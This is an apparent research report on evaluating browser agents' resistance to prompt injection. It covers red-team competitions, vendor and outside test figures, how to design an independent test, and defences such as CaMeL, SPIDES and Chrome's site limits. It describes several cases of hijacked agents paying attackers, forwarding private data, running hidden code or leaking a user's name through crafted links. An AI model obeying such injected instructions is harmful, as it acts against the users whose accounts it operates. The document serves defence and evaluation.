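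A vendor's low attack success rate can therefore be correct for the scenarios tested even when an outside researcher has found a working exploit. The rate is most useful for comparing models and safeguards within the tested setup, which doesn't cover someone who turns on "Act without asking" in a browser with a dozen extensions.

### What one working exploit proves

A reproducible exploit, such as the resignation email in Atlas, proves that an attack could cause harm in a particular version with particular settings. That refutes a claim of immunity, but the same attack may not work on the next version.

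How much a single demonstration shows about how often an attack works depends on the type of flaw. Manifold's forged click should work nearly every time its conditions hold, since the code accepts any click, so one demonstration is almost as informative as a thousand. One successful prompt injection shows much less, because the screenshots would look the same whether a puzzle worked on the first attempt or after 200 failures.

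Outside findings are also a biased sample. LayerX sells browser security, and Palo Alto Networks recommends its own Prisma Browser as protection in its account of the Gemini flaw. Companies like these get attention for successful attacks and almost none for reporting failed attempts. Their reports therefore can't show how often attacks succeed, and a product with many published exploits may just have attracted more researchers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are an exception because they published the refusals as well as the successful attacks.

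Independent checking is more valuable when whoever reports an exploit has a commercial motive, though the motive doesn't make the exploit false. The Hacker News independently inspected Anthropic's code, so the evidence for the forged click is stronger than the evidence for BioShocking. Such checking isn't always possible. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers in January but did not name the products, because the vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure. Readers can learn about the general design flaw but can't tell whether their own browser has it.

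### Attacks on real users

There is still little evidence that criminals are harming users of browser agents. The broadest search comes from Google, which in April 2026 reported on a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google looked for typical injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results.

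Most of what Google found was not criminal. Some website owners had planted pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others wanted to promote their business or keep AI agents away. One page was designed to trap agents in an endless stream of text. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete a visitor's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks and used none of the advanced methods researchers had published.

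The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The scan also didn't cover email or most social media, and it could find only wording that resembled known attacks. It counted malicious pages on the public web and didn't measure how many agents followed the instructions on them.

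By July, some attackers appeared to be trying to make money from prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used a fake documentation page for a Python library, with hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 license key by paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other used a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for agents to treat the fake site as authoritative. Both groups manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages.

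Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 language models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. The result shows that real criminal pages can work on some current models, but Zscaler tested its own agent in a sandbox, not a shipped browser agent, and Mascellino mentions no confirmed victims.

Incident databases need careful reading for the same reason. The OECD's incident monitor lists BioShocking because of its potential for harm, although LayerX attacked only its own test account. Counting such entries as attacks on users would overestimate the number of attacks. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) also credits the technique to both LayerX and the University of Washington, whose researchers had done a separate study.

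No vendor seems to have published how many injections its safeguards block in real use, or how many customers have lost money or data. The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring, since a large and profitable wave of thefts would probably have led to complaints. But a hijacked agent acts from the user's own account, so a forwarded email or small payment may look like something the user did. Only the vendors have the session records that could show how often this happens.

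## What an independent test would need

Vendors can attack their complete products, but they decide what to publish. Outside researchers publish more freely, but they mostly report single exploits, which can't show how often attacks work. An independent attack success rate for a browser agent as sold would address both problems. Nobody seems to have published one, though several tests already have some of the necessary parts.

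### The nearest existing tests

Gray Swan's public competitions collect attacks from people the vendors don't employ. The best documented, mentioned earlier, had 464 competitors and 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it and designed its 41 scenarios with the sponsors. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. The companies therefore influenced what people attacked, but the competitors wrote the attacks and didn't know which model they were facing.

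Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models, so these rates describe the models rather than the products. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions for success. The rest would probably still matter to users, because an action such as deleting files does harm even if the attack doesn't stay hidden.

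Dziemian and colleagues made a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from that competition. The benchmark in Anthropic's recent system cards is newer. It contains 1,130 attacks that worked on many of the target models, all from a round in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios covering tool use, coding and the operation of a graphical desktop. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan, the UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other developers. The system card says only that "we selected" the attacks, so readers can't tell how much of the choice was Anthropic's. CAISI had a smaller part in the original competition. It contributed to the methods of analysis and receives data for its own future tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

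Before these competitions, Gray Swan held the Agent Red Teaming (ART) challenge with the UK institute in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, and awarded $171,800 in prizes. On its *Agent Red Teaming* page, it promised expert judges from the British and American institutes. Zou, Lin and colleagues turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they said they would keep it private and update it through later competitions. Even though the benchmark was private, Claude models came so close to a perfect score that Anthropic had stopped reporting ART by July 2026.

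Government staff ran a more independent test in January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK institute attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. They developed attacks on some of the user tasks and measured them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and their best new one succeeded 81% of the time. For five harmful goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each goal to 80% with 25. The two institutes wrote the new attacks and CAISI published the results, but the target was a model in a simulated office rather than a product.

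Unlike the other tests, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a large collection of injections from the live web. The researchers, most of whom work at Perplexity, took pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Three commercial models then voted on which pages contained a real injection, and about 58,000 passed. This may be the closest thing to a public count of the injections a vendor's agent has encountered, but readers can't calculate a rate without the total number of pages read. The finished benchmark has 38,675 pages with an injection, each paired with a clean copy of the same page. The researchers used it to test models and detectors, including detectors they had trained on part of the same collection. They did not test Perplexity's browser, Comet.

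The security company PromptArmor wrote the attacks, ran the test and published the ranking in *FrontierBreach*. It based the attacks on its own research, planted them in office tasks from an existing benchmark and tried them on 22 models. The attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% against Claude Opus 5, 33.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor doesn't make any of these models, but alarming results help it sell its services. It reports a margin of error for each result, which vendors rarely do. The percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model. If those came from 42 tasks with five attempts each, the margins are too narrow, because attempts at the same task aren't independent.

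None of these tests measures a browser agent with its safeguards on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, announces a bounty that may come closer. Gray Swan is running it for three weeks against the agent harnesses that customers use, and Reflection is sponsoring it with other AI companies.

### Two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Results for the same model can differ greatly depending on who tests it. In Anthropic's run of the 28-scenario benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20.0% chance of breaking a scenario. OpenAI reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks on the same model succeeded. Anthropic's figure is 400 times as high, but the two measure different things.

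Some of the gap comes from the number of attempts. With a single attempt, the success rate in Anthropic's run was 3.1%, still about 60 times OpenAI's figure. Most of the rest seems to come from the type of attack, since OpenAI's 0.05% covers direct injections and the shared benchmark uses indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added an indirect result of 3.77% for Sol to its system card in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this as an average over individual attempts, in scenarios similar to those of Gray Swan's competition. The two companies' results for single indirect attempts were therefore close, at 3.1% and 3.77%.

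The two tests may have agreed partly by chance. OpenAI's attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks had helped train Sol, while Anthropic replayed attacks that people had written for other models. The tests also ranked OpenAI's models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, Luna did best at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and then Sol. In Anthropic's, Sol did best, followed by Terra and then Luna, which attackers with 15 attempts broke 43.9% of the time. The differences in OpenAI's test may be too small to mean anything, but they don't confirm Anthropic's ranking.

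The 20.0% also comes from a competitor. Anthropic helped create the benchmark, and its own Opus 5 did best, at 2.0%. That doesn't make the result wrong. As in the bug bounties, Anthropic turned off safeguards for its own models but not for others, which if anything favored its rivals. It also warned readers that results for models the contestants had attacked directly weren't comparable with the rest. But Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to publish a figure that suited them, 20.0% and 0.05% respectively. A tester that sold neither model would have had less reason to prefer one figure over the other.

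### What the tester should attack

An independent test should use the product that customers use, with its default settings and all its safeguards on. Results for the model alone can be much higher or lower than the product's, since safeguards block attacks and browser features create new openings. The tester should buy ordinary accounts without telling the vendor, which could treat them differently if it knew they belonged to testers. A second run should use the riskiest setting available, such as Claude's "Act without asking," since some customers will choose it.

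The tester also has to record which version it attacked, and the model's name isn't enough. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Anthropic's Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them. A useful record would include the date, the browser or extension version, the subscription plan, the permission settings and, if the vendor will supply it, the model behind each response.

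The scenarios should be new to the vendor. If engineers have trained the agent on a scenario, its resistance to attacks there may show only that it learned that case. The tester should also divide the tasks as CAISI did, developing attacks on one set and measuring them on another. Otherwise an attack may depend on a detail of one user request that a real attacker wouldn't know.

### Who should write the attacks

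The vendor should not select the attackers, and it should not have trained the agent against them, which rules out results like OpenAI's 0.05%. The tester needs human and automated attackers, and both need to practice on the complete product.

Chen and colleagues show how much a test can miss without this adaptation. When they replayed injections from their collection unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. They then used a program to analyze each failure and rewrite the injection, and the average success rate across the agents they tested rose to 78.79%, with a maximum of 95.41%. Real attacks from the live web show what criminals and pranksters do now, but they are a weak test unless someone revises them.

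The tester should report separately how many hours, queries and dollars the attackers used to develop the attacks on a private copy of the product, and how many times each finished attack reached the agent under test. A single count of attempts, like the one in Gray Swan's competitions, combines the two.

The tester should report results separately for each class of attack and each place where an attacker can plant text, because an average can hide a weak spot. For browser agents, the places tested should also include other extensions and information carried over from earlier sessions.

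### What to count

Wherever possible, a program should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking what happened, for example whether a file reached the attacker's address. Dziemian and colleagues used such a check in 39 of their 41 scenarios. The agent must also have no access to this program. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that the test environment is part of what an agent can attack, and that agents can earn high scores by exploiting flaws in it instead of doing the task. A browser agent that found a checking script in a page might also treat the page as a test and behave better than usual.

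The tester should run the same user tasks on clean copies of the pages, which the paired design of *BrowseSafe++* makes possible. The agent's completion and false-alarm rates on those copies show whether it seems resistant only because it is incapable or overcautious.

False alarms are common enough to matter. When Chen and colleagues asked models to identify pages with injections, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 about 4% to 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge more than a quarter of all pages. Its false-alarm rate was roughly 7% to 9% on the pages it did judge, but 20% to 24% when the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. A tester should decide how to treat refusals before seeing the results, since the choice can more than double the rate.

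The tester also needs the right to publish, agreed in writing before the first attack. The vendor should get time to fix serious flaws and a chance to reply, but no veto, because if vendors can block publication, the published results will leave out the bad ones. After the fixes, the tester should repeat the old attacks and add new ones by people who know about the fixes, since the old attacks alone can't show whether the fixes stop other attacks.

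### How many scenarios a claim requires

The number of scenarios depends on how low a rate the tester hopes to support, and the tester can find it by working the zero-success formula backwards. To support "under 1%" at 95% confidence, the number of scenarios, *n*, must be large enough that an agent failing 1% of the time would survive them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

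The tester therefore needs 299 scenarios. The same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995 for "under 0.1%." One failure doesn't rule out either claim, but the tester would then need considerably more scenarios.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Scenarios needed with no failures | Scenarios needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

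The tester must choose the number of scenarios in advance. If the tester kept adding scenarios after each failure until the result met the target, the result would no longer have 95% confidence.

Anthropic's largest browser test had 129 scenarios, and supporting even the 1% claim would take more than twice as many. The scenarios also have to be independent, so ten copies of a shopping site with different product names don't count as ten. The tester would need to vary the sites, tasks, harmful goals and people writing the attacks.

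A product also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the claim of "under 1%," but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 scenarios without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.035%, or one failure in roughly 2,800 scenarios. A vendor with a good product might reasonably prefer a larger test that allows a few failures.

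Making a separate claim about each class of attack requires more scenarios. If the tester spreads 299 scenarios evenly over the six classes described earlier, each class gets about 50, and no failures in 50 supports only a claim that the failure rate for that class is under 5.8%. Supporting a claim of under 1% for every class would take 6 × 299 = 1,794 scenarios.

### What it would cost

Running the agents would cost little compared with the rest of the test. Saban's 100 automated browser attacks cost about $10. At that price, ten attacks in each of 299 scenarios would cost about $300, and ten in each of 2,995 scenarios would cost about $3,000. Long tasks on newer models could cost many times more and still be a small part of the budget. Time could be a bigger problem, because testers can't speed up a shipped browser and subscriptions have usage limits. If each session took five minutes,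 the smaller test would occupy one machine for about ten days and the larger one for more than three months.

Good attackers cost much more. Prizes came to about $1,000 per scenario in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and about $3,900 per harmful behavior in ART. If prize money grew in proportion to the number of scenarios, 299 scenarios would cost between $0.3 million and $1.2 million, and 2,995 between $2.9 million and $11.7 million. These rough estimates leave out the cost of staff to build the scenarios. But each set of prizes bought attacks on many models, 13 in the competition and 22 in ART, so several products could share the cost.

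A government institute or a group of vendors could afford to test for "under 1%." Testing for "under 0.1%" would be hard to do mostly by hand, so the tester would probably have to generate scenarios and attacks automatically. But scenarios generated this way tend to resemble one another, and when they do, 2,995 of them don't count as 2,995 independent tests. It may not currently be possible to get a credible independent result of "under 0.1%" for a browser agent at a reasonable price.

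### Products that change or disappear

Vendors update their agents often and without notice, so by the time a tester publishes, customers may be using a different version. A tester can limit the problem by finishing within a few weeks and by repeating a small set of fixed attacks and ordinary tasks at the beginning, middle and end. If the agent starts behaving very differently on this repeated set, the tester shouldn't average results from before and after the change. The vendor could also freeze a version for the tester, but then someone has to confirm that customers receive the same one.

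An old result is still useful if the report gives the test date and product version, because it shows how that version did against a serious attempt to attack it. Customers who want to know about the current version need regular, smaller retests with new attacks.

Retired models make it harder to check earlier work. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare his results with published ones, but Anthropic withdrew the model first. He examined six papers on attacking agents that operate computers. For four of them, the main target model was no longer available and the researchers hadn't released the text of their best attacks, so nobody outside those teams can repeat the experiments. A company may also withdraw a model during a test program. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not included in the bug bounty in mid-2026 because the company had withdrawn them under a US export-control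 order.

Vendors could keep retired models available to approved testers for a year or so. Until they do, testers should save complete records of their sessions, including screenshots and the agent's actions, so that others can at least check how they counted successes.

### Whether to publish the attacks

Other researchers need the attacks to reproduce a test, but criminals could also use them if they were published. The risk is greatest for attacks that beat strong models. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 benchmark attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the benchmark attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded against Opus 4.5.

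The researchers used this difference to decide what to release. They published the test software and 95 attacks on the Qwen model, all of which had failed against every closed commercial model. Each AI company in the partnership received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the British and American institutes received everything. This seems sensible, because the institutes can check the results without criminals getting a ready supply of attacks.

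A company that receives the attacks can train on them, so a good result against the same collection next year would show much less. The tester therefore needs new attacks for each round and should withhold some from vendors until the retest is over. It can still immediately publish the number of attacks, their classes, the budget and the rules for counting success, since none of these would help a criminal much.

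### Permission to test

A tester who attacks an agent in their own account, using text on their own pages, doesn't put anyone else's data at risk. But they may still break the vendor's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a product's protections. The vendor can then close the account and end the test. These terms do little to stop criminals, but they discourage researchers who would publish under their own names.

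The legal risk varies by country and by how the product works. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. An agent that runs on the tester's own laptop probably carries less risk than OpenAI's cloud browser, where the attack takes place on the company's computers.

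In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbor," a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. Bug bounty programs often include a similar promise, but it normally covers only the kinds of flaw the program accepts, and it may limit what the researcher can publish. A test of success rates needs broader protection because most of its attacks will fail, and the failures are part of the result.

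An agreement could be fairly short. The tester would use only its own accounts and invented data, report serious flaws privately and wait a fixed period before publishing. The vendor would promise not to sue the tester, block publication, close the accounts or treat them differently from other customers' accounts. If a vendor worried about a flood of attacks from people who merely call themselves researchers, it could require testers to register with a third party, such as one of the government institutes, which would keep the account names secret until the test was over.

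### Lessons from antivirus testing

Independent laboratories have tested antivirus software for decades, and their methods meet several of these requirements. They run the complete product, typically expose it to hundreds of malicious files or websites, and report false alarms as well as detections. Their history also includes failures by both vendors and testers.

In 2015 three laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, revoked their ratings of products from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. The company had submitted versions that relied on Bitdefender's detection engine, but the versions most of its customers used had that engine switched off. A vendor of browser agents could similarly give testers stricter safeguards than its customers get, so testers should buy their own accounts.

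Two years later, the security company CrowdStrike sued a testing firm, NSS Labs, to stop it from releasing a test of CrowdStrike's software, arguing that the test violated CrowdStrike's terms. A judge declined to block the release, and NSS published. But when the companies settled in 2019, NSS withdrew the results and acknowledged that it hadn't configured the product properly. Testers therefore need protection from vendors, who in turn need a way to correct mistakes in the tests. Publishing the full configuration with the results would let a vendor point out errors without letting it suppress the test.

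Antivirus tests have also become saturated, with most major products scoring close to the maximum. They mostly use malware already in circulation, with the same samples for every product. This is a reasonable way to measure protection against mass attacks, but it provides little evidence about protection against an attacker who buys one product and keeps trying until an attack succeeds. A browser-agent test that used only injections collected from the web would have the same weakness.

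The most persistent problem is money, because vendors often pay the laboratories that rate them, and a laboratory that regularly gives bad ratings may lose customers. Gray Swan is in a similar position, since it organizes competitions that AI companies sponsor and supplies Anthropic with Shade. Its results aren't necessarily biased, and its competitions have embarrassed several sponsors. But it would be harder for any one company to reward a good score or punish a bad one if every vendor paid into a shared fund and the tester chose which products to attack and when.

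## How to judge a claim of robustness

A company can claim in the same announcement that it fixed an attack and that its browser agent is safe, but the two claims need very different evidence. The claim of safety extends beyond that one attack to attacks nobody has invented yet and to every account the user might connect. The table ranks four common claims from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
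|---|---|---|
| "We found and fixed this attack" | A reproducible attack on a named version, many replays and rewordings on the new version, and a check that ordinary tasks still work | Any other attack |
| "This version resists this set of attacks" | Success rates per attempt and per scenario, with the settings, the attempt budget and the source of the attacks | Attacks outside the set |
| "It resists attackers who adapt" | Skilled attackers who know the safeguards and have enough tries at the complete current product to learn from failure | An attacker with more time or a new idea |
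| "It is safe for this use" | A success rate, the damage one success could do, how often attacks turn up, and a stated level of acceptable loss | A change in the product, the attackers or the use |

Unlike the other claims, the claim about safety depends on what a hijacker could gain, so an attack success rate alone can't settle it. An agent that obeys a third of injections might be safe enough to compare prices on public websites while logged out of everything, because a hijacker would gain little. Running a payroll might still be too risky for an agent that resists 99.9% of them.

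### Anthropic on Claude in Chrome

When Anthropic announced the general release of Claude in Chrome in 2026, it wrote that it had tested its safeguards to make sure the extension was "safe to use for browser-based work." Some parts of that statement have more support than others.

In Anthropic's tests with the safeguards on, no attack succeeded against three recent models, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. This is good evidence that those versions resist a set of attacks from professional red-teamers. It doesn't show that they resist attackers who adapt, because Anthropic doesn't report letting the red-teamers revise their attacks to get past the safeguards.

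The tested software also roughly matches the product. Anthropic reports two tests. It ran the older one in Claude Cowork, and probably the newer one too. According to Anthropic's help page, the extension's side panel now runs as a Cowork session on the Max, Ultra and Team plans, so the results probably apply to those customers. Enterprise customers get the older version until an administrator turns on Cowork in the cloud, so the results may not apply to them.

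The evidence doesn't fully support the words "safe" and "browser-based work." The announcement recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, while the help page strongly advises against using it in work accounts with sensitive company data, which many dashboards and portals contain. Anthropic also rates the successful attacks on Fable 5 as low severity but doesn't describe them, so readers can't judge whether the same weakness could do more harm in a different account.

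The closest outside evidence is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's comparable setting. This is stronger evidence than another internal test because outsiders wrote the scenarios, but they had optimized the attacks against Opus 4.7. The sample is also small enough that, even with no scenario broken, the upper bound on the share that could be broken is 4.1%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test did not cover the safeguards built into either company's Chrome extension.

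To support the whole sentence, Anthropic would need to let outside attackers test the extension itself with auto mode on, give them time to adapt to it, and let them publish what they found. It would also need to say which tasks it considers safe. "Safe for research and form-filling on sites without sensitive data" would be easier to defend and would match the advice on its help page.

### OpenAI on its response loop

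In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was optimistic its rapid response loop "can continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time." This is a forecast, but the word "continue" implies that the loop had already reduced the risk. In the same paragraph, OpenAI doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved.

The published evidence supports the narrowest claim in the table. OpenAI's attacker found the resignation email, and OpenAI trained and released a new model. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* adds that, according to OpenAI, the updated agent noticed the injection and asked the user what to do. OpenAI did not publish how many other attacks worked before and after the update.

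Even a large drop in the attack success rate wouldn't by itself show that real-world risk fell, because risk also depends on how many attacks users encounter and how much damage the successful ones do. If criminals never used the class of attack that OpenAI fixed, the fix had little immediate effect on users, though it may have prevented later harm. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its platform, so it may hold some of the missing data.

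To help readers judge the forecast, OpenAI could keep a copy of the agent from before a round of the loop, then give new attackers the same budget against the old and new versions. It could also publish how many real injections it detects per million sessions, how many succeed, and how long users wait for a fix after an attack is discovered. Atlas has closed, so these numbers would have to come from the products that replaced it. GPT-Red's later results make the forecast more plausible because training greatly reduced the success of a whole family of attacks, but they concern models, not harm to users.

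### The Decoder on Opus 5

In July 2026, The Decoder ran a headline saying that Opus 5 "may have solved browser-based prompt injection." The article itself explains that the rate of zero holds only with auto mode on, so the headline credits the model alone with a result that the model and its safeguards achieved together.

The bigger problem is the word "solved." The test showed that one configuration stopped a particular set of attacks. Even for attacks of that kind, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. The word "may" makes the headline less definite but adds no evidence about attacks that no one has written yet.

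About a month later, an attack on a related product showed why that matters. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, Simon Willison describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to unpack an archive and run malicious code hidden inside it. Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a hostile instruction. The attack also targeted a coding tool, so it doesn't refute the browser result, but the action check that had helped produce the zeros let the malicious code run.

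No finite test could justify a headline that says "solved." A long record of failed attempts by well-funded attackers with full access would make that headline more reasonable, and a guarantee that didn't depend on the model's judgment would make it more reasonable still. On the evidence available in July, an accurate headline would have been "Opus 5 with Anthropic's safeguards stops every attack in a 129-scenario test."

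### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Vendors can also claim that an agent can't cause certain kinds of harm even after an attacker has hijacked it. An engineer can check this claim by tracing what the agent can read and do, and clever wording in an attack doesn't weaken the claim. Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish between what an agent cannot do, because of its architecture, and what it will not do, because of its training. The two can look identical from outside, since the agent doesn't act in either case.

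CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to today's meeting requests, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward confidential messages.

1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the email. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, picks out the meeting requests and drafts a reply to each.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns values such as a proposed date.
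3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a set of policies. One policy might allow private data to go only to people entitled to read it.

The attack fails because the program has no forwarding step and no email can add one. The hidden text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong date. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that isolating the planner may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen action, so CaMeL also needs the policies in step 4.

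Engineers can inspect whether untrusted text reaches the planner and whether the policies make sense. Checking the interpreter is harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it runs a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexibility prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. Connecting several protected agents can also break the guarantee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent put a summary of untrusted data into its instructions to another. The second agent treated the injection in the summary as part of its instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

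CaMeL is hard to apply to browsers because its planner can't see the screen, and a click may do anything from closing a banner to deleting an account. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo's simulated offices. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could mislead the agent about which branch to take. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

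The protection made the system much less useful. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. Of 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected system completed 62 when allowed five attempts at each and only 31 when allowed one.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that loses much less. The design relies on website operators to label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and to state who may see private data. On a shopping page, the agent would see the price, but the software would replace a customer's review and the user's saved card number with placeholders. The agent can ask to see the review, but from then on it needs the user's approval for any action that might use the user's account.

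To test this, Zverev and colleagues let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded, which follows from the design regardless of how inventive the attacker was. SOPGuard, the defense that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, failed in 53% to 73% of cases under the same conditions. It checks only transfers between sites, so it doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to post private account details in a public comment on the same site.

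SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and on two of the five models it did better than every other configuration, including the unprotected agent. Completed tasks needed an average of 1.84 approvals each. But the guarantee assumes that operators label their pages correctly, that the user's list of trusted sites is right, and that the user never approves a harmful action. SPIDES also reads a page's structure as text, so it doesn't cover agents that work from screenshots.

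### The limits in Chrome

Google has put a looser version of these ideas into a product. Parker describes "Agent Origin Sets," which divide the sites relevant to a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If someone asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, it might be able to read the recipe site and act on the grocer's site but have no access to the user's bank. The browser enforces the lists, and engineers can inspect that enforcement.

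A model selects the sites relevant to the task. It isn't given untrusted web content, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google hasn't explained how the model selects sites or how well its selections hold up against malicious input. Restricting the agent to those sites also doesn't stop attacks that stay within them. If the task involves a mailbox, for example, the restriction won't stop the agent from forwarding mail.

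Google's first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading a frame from another site in early 2026. A buyer should therefore ask which version of the limit the browser now uses. Stricter site lists would interrupt more tasks that need an unexpected site, and Google says it is adjusting the lists to reduce unnecessary friction.

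Chrome's User Alignment Critic checks the agent's actions without receiving a page's raw content. Engineers can confirm that limit, but a model decides which actions to veto, and it can make mistakes. If a fake invoice gives the wrong account number, the critic may allow a payment to that account because it looks like what the user asked for. The critic can also reject harmless actions, and Google has not published how often either error occurs.

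Chrome also has a fixed rule that the agent can use a web address it composes only if the address is already known and public, because an address can carry stolen data in its text. Willison describes a hole in a similar rule for Claude's chat assistant, which could open only addresses from the user, search results or pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped letting Claude follow links from fetched pages. This blocked that route however an attacker worded the request, which retraining the model could not have guaranteed.

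### Logging out and asking the user

Logged-out browsing is the easiest limit for an ordinary person to check. OpenAI recommended it for Atlas whenever a task didn't need an account, and Anthropic suggests a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. The user can open the profile and see which sites they are logged in to. If there are none, a hijacked agent can't read their email or spend from a saved card, regardless of how the model behaves. It can still return false information or leak what the user typed into the request. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything that requires an account.

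OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it because the restriction doesn't rely on a model's judgment, though an injection can still affect ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode wasn't meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

An engineer can verify the confirmations that follow a fixed list, such as Chrome's for banking sites. Most others depend on a model to decide whether to ask and then on the user to notice that something is wrong.

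Users are not very good at catching dangerous actions when asked for permission. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automated check did better. Even so, the testers were far from the perfect user that SPIDES assumes. A few confirmations before irreversible steps are probably more useful than dozens of routine ones.

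### The dispute over acceptable risk

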